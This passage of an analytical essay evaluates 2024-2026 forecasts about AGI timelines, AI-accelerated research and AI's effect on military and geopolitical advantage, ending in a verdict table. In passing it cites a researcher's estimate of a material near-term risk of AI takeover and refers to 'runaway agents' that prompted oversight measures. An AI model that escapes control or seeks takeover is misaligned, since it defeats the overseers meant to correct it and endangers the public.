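Doubling the pace of research once is different from starting a process that keeps accelerating. The difference depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and every doubling of total research effort improves AI software by r doublings. Better software then acts like a larger research staff. The time needed for each doubling of software quality, compared with the one before, is

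2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last if r is 1.2, so progress accelerates, and about 19% more time if r is 0.8, so progress slows. METR's finding isn't enough to determine r, because a single speedup is consistent with either case and people still do much of the work.

METR's researchers saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But they said their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and they weren't confident in it. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't check the most important evidence on whether the process could sustain itself.

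Several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Zvi, who takes these dangers very seriously, thought that people had revised their views too much. A week later, in *AI #195*, he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

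OpenAI's table allows a cruder projection for 2027. If the odds of success keep growing at the rate they did from March to October, agents will complete about 87% of the tasks in both groups by December 2027. That would be a large change, but the tasks don't include projects that take weeks and require someone to decide what is worth doing. Whether agents met Aschenbrenner's definition would then depend on whether they had also learned to do that work. Kannegieter could still be right about 2027, but by a much smaller margin than seemed likely when he wrote.

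### Why AGI might not decide a contest

Horowitz and Kahn question the idea of a race to AGI because a race needs a finish line and researchers can't agree on what AGI is. They also argue that countries gain from a technology according to how well they use it. They compare AI with electricity, which took more than a century to get from Benjamin Franklin's experiments to ordinary homes, and with the combustion engine. A German invented the engine in 1876, but Germany did not monopolize cars, and Ford became the early leader through better production methods.

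In an essay summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also thought it was misguided to treat AGI as a milestone, because AI's important effects will depend on its slow spread through society. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) called AGI an arbitrary term that might matter to industry insiders but should not guide national policy.

Aschenbrenner answers the historical comparison by arguing that AI, unlike electricity, could do research on itself. If AI improves itself, the leader's advantage could grow too quickly for the usual spread of technology to erode it. A skeptic therefore needs a reason to think that even a very large lead in intelligence would not be decisive.

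*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, takes no position on when AGI might arrive. Its central point is that opponents adapt, partly by making themselves unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can cross a river by either of two bridges, and the defender has enough troops to hold one. If the defender picks a bridge by tossing a coin, the attack will succeed half the time, whether a mediocre officer or a perfect intelligence plans it. Weisiger notes that Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was brilliant, but was also a gamble that faster French and British generals could have turned into a disaster. AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

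That argument works only if the attacker's options stay the same. A superior intelligence might read the defender's messages, or find a way to cross the river without a bridge. Weisiger answers that new weapons lead to new defenses. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the other side's main target. An army that relied on AGI would therefore have to keep replacing its equipment, and factories would limit how fast it could.

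He considers cyberattacks the area where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. Even there, he argues, an attacker has no reliable way to reach a computer that isn't connected to a network. Attackers can sometimes do it, as when the Stuxnet program reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear site, probably on a USB drive, before its discovery in 2010. But a successful operation against one site is far from leaving a whole country defenseless.

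### Nuclear weapons, politics and judgment

A state with nuclear weapons can threaten ruin even when it is losing a conventional war. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AGI is unlikely to change this. An attacker could be safe from retaliation only if it destroyed practically all the state's nuclear weapons at once. If it could destroy each of 100 weapons with 99% reliability, and the outcomes were independent, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. The defender can also add decoys, move weapons at random and keep some off the network, and the attacker can't rehearse the operation under real conditions. A flaw shared by the entire arsenal would change the odds, but the attacker's leader would have to stake the country's survival on an untested plan to exploit it. Fearon is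 more worried that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

Victory in battle also doesn't ensure political success. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, though not for lack of military strength. He expects that people would be more resistant to a conqueror's propaganda if they knew AGI was writing it.

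Lindsay adds an institutional argument that automation makes military forces more dependent on people. Military writers describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can speed up observing, automated weapons can speed up acting, and AI can fill in missing data, but someone still has to choose the goals and decide what the information means for them. The missing review before the strike on the school at Minab is an example of that judgment being left out.

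Lindsay's argument is weaker if leaders hand judgment over to AI, because institutions limit the value of speed only as long as they choose to. An organization that loses to a faster rival will be tempted to remove its slowest reviewers, and the Pentagon has already cut its civilian-harm teams, even without AGI.

### How far behind China and open models are

The claim that rivals keep up is the easiest part of the argument to test. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open models, which anyone can download. The two estimates now measure almost the same thing, because the strongest open models of September 2026 came from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot.

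By autumn, the gap between American and Chinese models was visible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's general index in late September, while Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own best model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in October, about eight months after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%. V4.1 Flash was not China's strongest model, so China's lag may have been shorter. It scored under 6% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, where the leading American model was already far ahead. Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that closed American models had a large lead in December.

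A lag can stay the same in months while the gap in ability grows. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag equals about eight points. If the American leaders have doubled their pace to 28 points a year and Chinese developers have not, the gap after one year would be 22 points, and Chinese developers would need about 19 months to reach the level the leaders had by then. If Chinese developers get the same help from their own AI, the lag could stay at seven months, but the gap would still grow to 16 points.

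Horowitz and Kahn were right that Chinese companies were keeping pace in 2025, and no American lab had an insurmountable lead by December 2026. But they assumed roughly steady progress. METR's finding is the best reason so far to doubt that assumption, though it concerns only one company.

### Whether any state has gained a lasting advantage

The United States has had the best models throughout this period, but there is no public evidence that they have given it lasting dominance over another power. It used them in a war with a much weaker country and still did not get what it wanted. American companies have also had trouble keeping adversaries from using their models. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers in the GTG-1002 case used Claude, as did the Iran-linked group that tried to target American ships.

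Restricted models such as Mythos Preview come closer to providing an exclusive advantage. But Anthropic used its head start mainly to get software flaws fixed, which helps anyone who installs the updates, including America's rivals.

Cryptography could be a more serious case. In early December, according to Zvi, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement on recent cryptographic advances. The government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Zvi treated the news as an example of AI gaining abilities nobody had planned for, but he was still waiting for the details. A state that could secretly read its rivals' encrypted messages for even a few months would have a large advantage. By warning everyone to change their encryption, the agencies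 also shortened any such advantage.

The main claim is about AGI, so none of this tests it. A lead of several months in today's models has not been decisive, but Aschenbrenner didn't say it would be.

### Governments took up the idea anyway

The July 2025 CNAS commentary praised the White House's new AI plan for omitting the term "AGI", but fourteen months later the White House was using a stronger term.

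Congress had already acted on Senator Rounds' idea in December 2025, when it passed a defense authorization act requiring the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is to study how AI could develop into AGI, what rivals are doing and how the military should prepare. Its report is due in early 2027.

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor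 and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

Official interest is weak evidence that AGI is near, since officials rely heavily on what the companies tell them. These steps deal mostly with accidents and oversight, which the year's runaway agents had made urgent, and none amounts to the Manhattan Project-like program that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted.

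They could still affect the balance of power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. A government that thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons may attack first. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how far the other has progressed. An incident channel could reduce that danger. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the danger is speed, because it encourages companies and states to cut corners. The accord addresses his concern only to the extent that the companies choose to honor it.

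### How other forecasters did

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. Its writers graded it in February 2026 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

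The same scenario looks better on research speed. Zvi judged METR's result to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and a rough calculation supports him. The story has AI tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. Suppose that algorithms had accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress and computing power for the rest. If AI's contribution alone raised the total pace to 1.8 times the old rate, the pace of algorithmic progress must have risen by a factor m for which

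0.5 + 0.5m = 1.8

That makes m 2.6 in October 2026, close to the scenario's figure for January 2027. The result depends on METR's uncertain estimates and on the assumed half.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, changed his forecast twice. By the end of 2025 he expected AI to take over programming around 2030, but after METR's report his baseline forecast was again an intelligence explosion in 2027. Either forecast could prove accurate, so a fair record must include both.

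Professional forecasters made larger mistakes about benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it an average chance of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. FRI's 2026 panel predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050, and its superforecasters predicted 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

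Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved later while the expert surveys moved earlier. In spring 2023, its users expected "weakly general AI" in about 2026. By July 2026, they expected it in August 2028. Their expected date for a full general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024 and later moved to October 2032. Part of the delay may reflect the site's unusual conditions, since the full version requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

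The table compares three forecasts for the end of 2027, each scored by its own definition of AGI. Lindsay's "approximately zero" again counts as 1%.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay, November 2025 | 1% | 0.98 | under 0.001 |
| AI researchers, survey of 2023 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Metaculus users, end of 2024 | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

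Zvi warned in November that if 2027 passes quietly, people will say that everyone who feared otherwise has been discredited. He compared those who had feared otherwise to Nate Silver, who gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance in 2016 when others gave her 99%. After she lost, Silver's Brier score was 0.50 and the others' was 0.98, where lower is better. This defense applies only to forecasts that include a probability, and Aschenbrenner's "as soon as 2027" does not.

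So far, the security skeptics haven't done clearly worse than these groups. Their low expectations of language models resemble the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad. Horowitz and Kahn's caution about AGI is consistent with the FRI panel's views, while Lindsay is far more certain than any of the panels. People much closer to the technology also underestimated progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose forecasts are well regarded, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and according to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

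### Verdicts

The claims by people who expected AGI sooner follow the skeptics' claims.

| Date | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | "AGI by 2027" is too bullish (Kannegieter) | Open | No system meets Aschenbrenner's definition, but 2027 has not begun |
| September 2025 | Superintelligence isn't imminent (Horowitz and Kahn) | Not scoreable | No deadline, though none had appeared 15 months later |
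| November 2025 | The chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 is about zero (Lindsay) | Open | None of the dates has come |
| July and September 2025 | AGI has no agreed definition or finish line (CNAS, Horowitz and Kahn) | Held | OpenAI announced an "AGI era" without formally claiming AGI |
| September 2025 | Chinese companies are increasingly keeping pace (Horowitz and Kahn) | Held | The average lag was about seven months, though faster American progress could widen the gap |
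| September 2025 | AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability (Fearon) | Open | There is no AGI to test it |
| November 2025 | Being first to AGI will bring smaller military advantages than people expect (Weisiger) | Open | The lead in today's models has not been decisive, but they aren't AGI |
| September 2024 | AGI is one to three years away (the forecast Blumenthal cited) | Open | The first two years passed without it, and the third ends in September 2027 |
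| January 2025 | AGI will arrive within Trump's term (Altman) | Open | The term ends in January 2029 |
| April 2025 | The pace of progress in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Failed | About 65% of the forecast pace, by the authors' own count |
| April 2025 | Superhuman programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year (*AI 2027*) | Open | It is a scenario, and the dates have not come |
| September 2025 | AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027 (Brundage) | Open | Astra still failed more than half of the workflows on AutomationBench |
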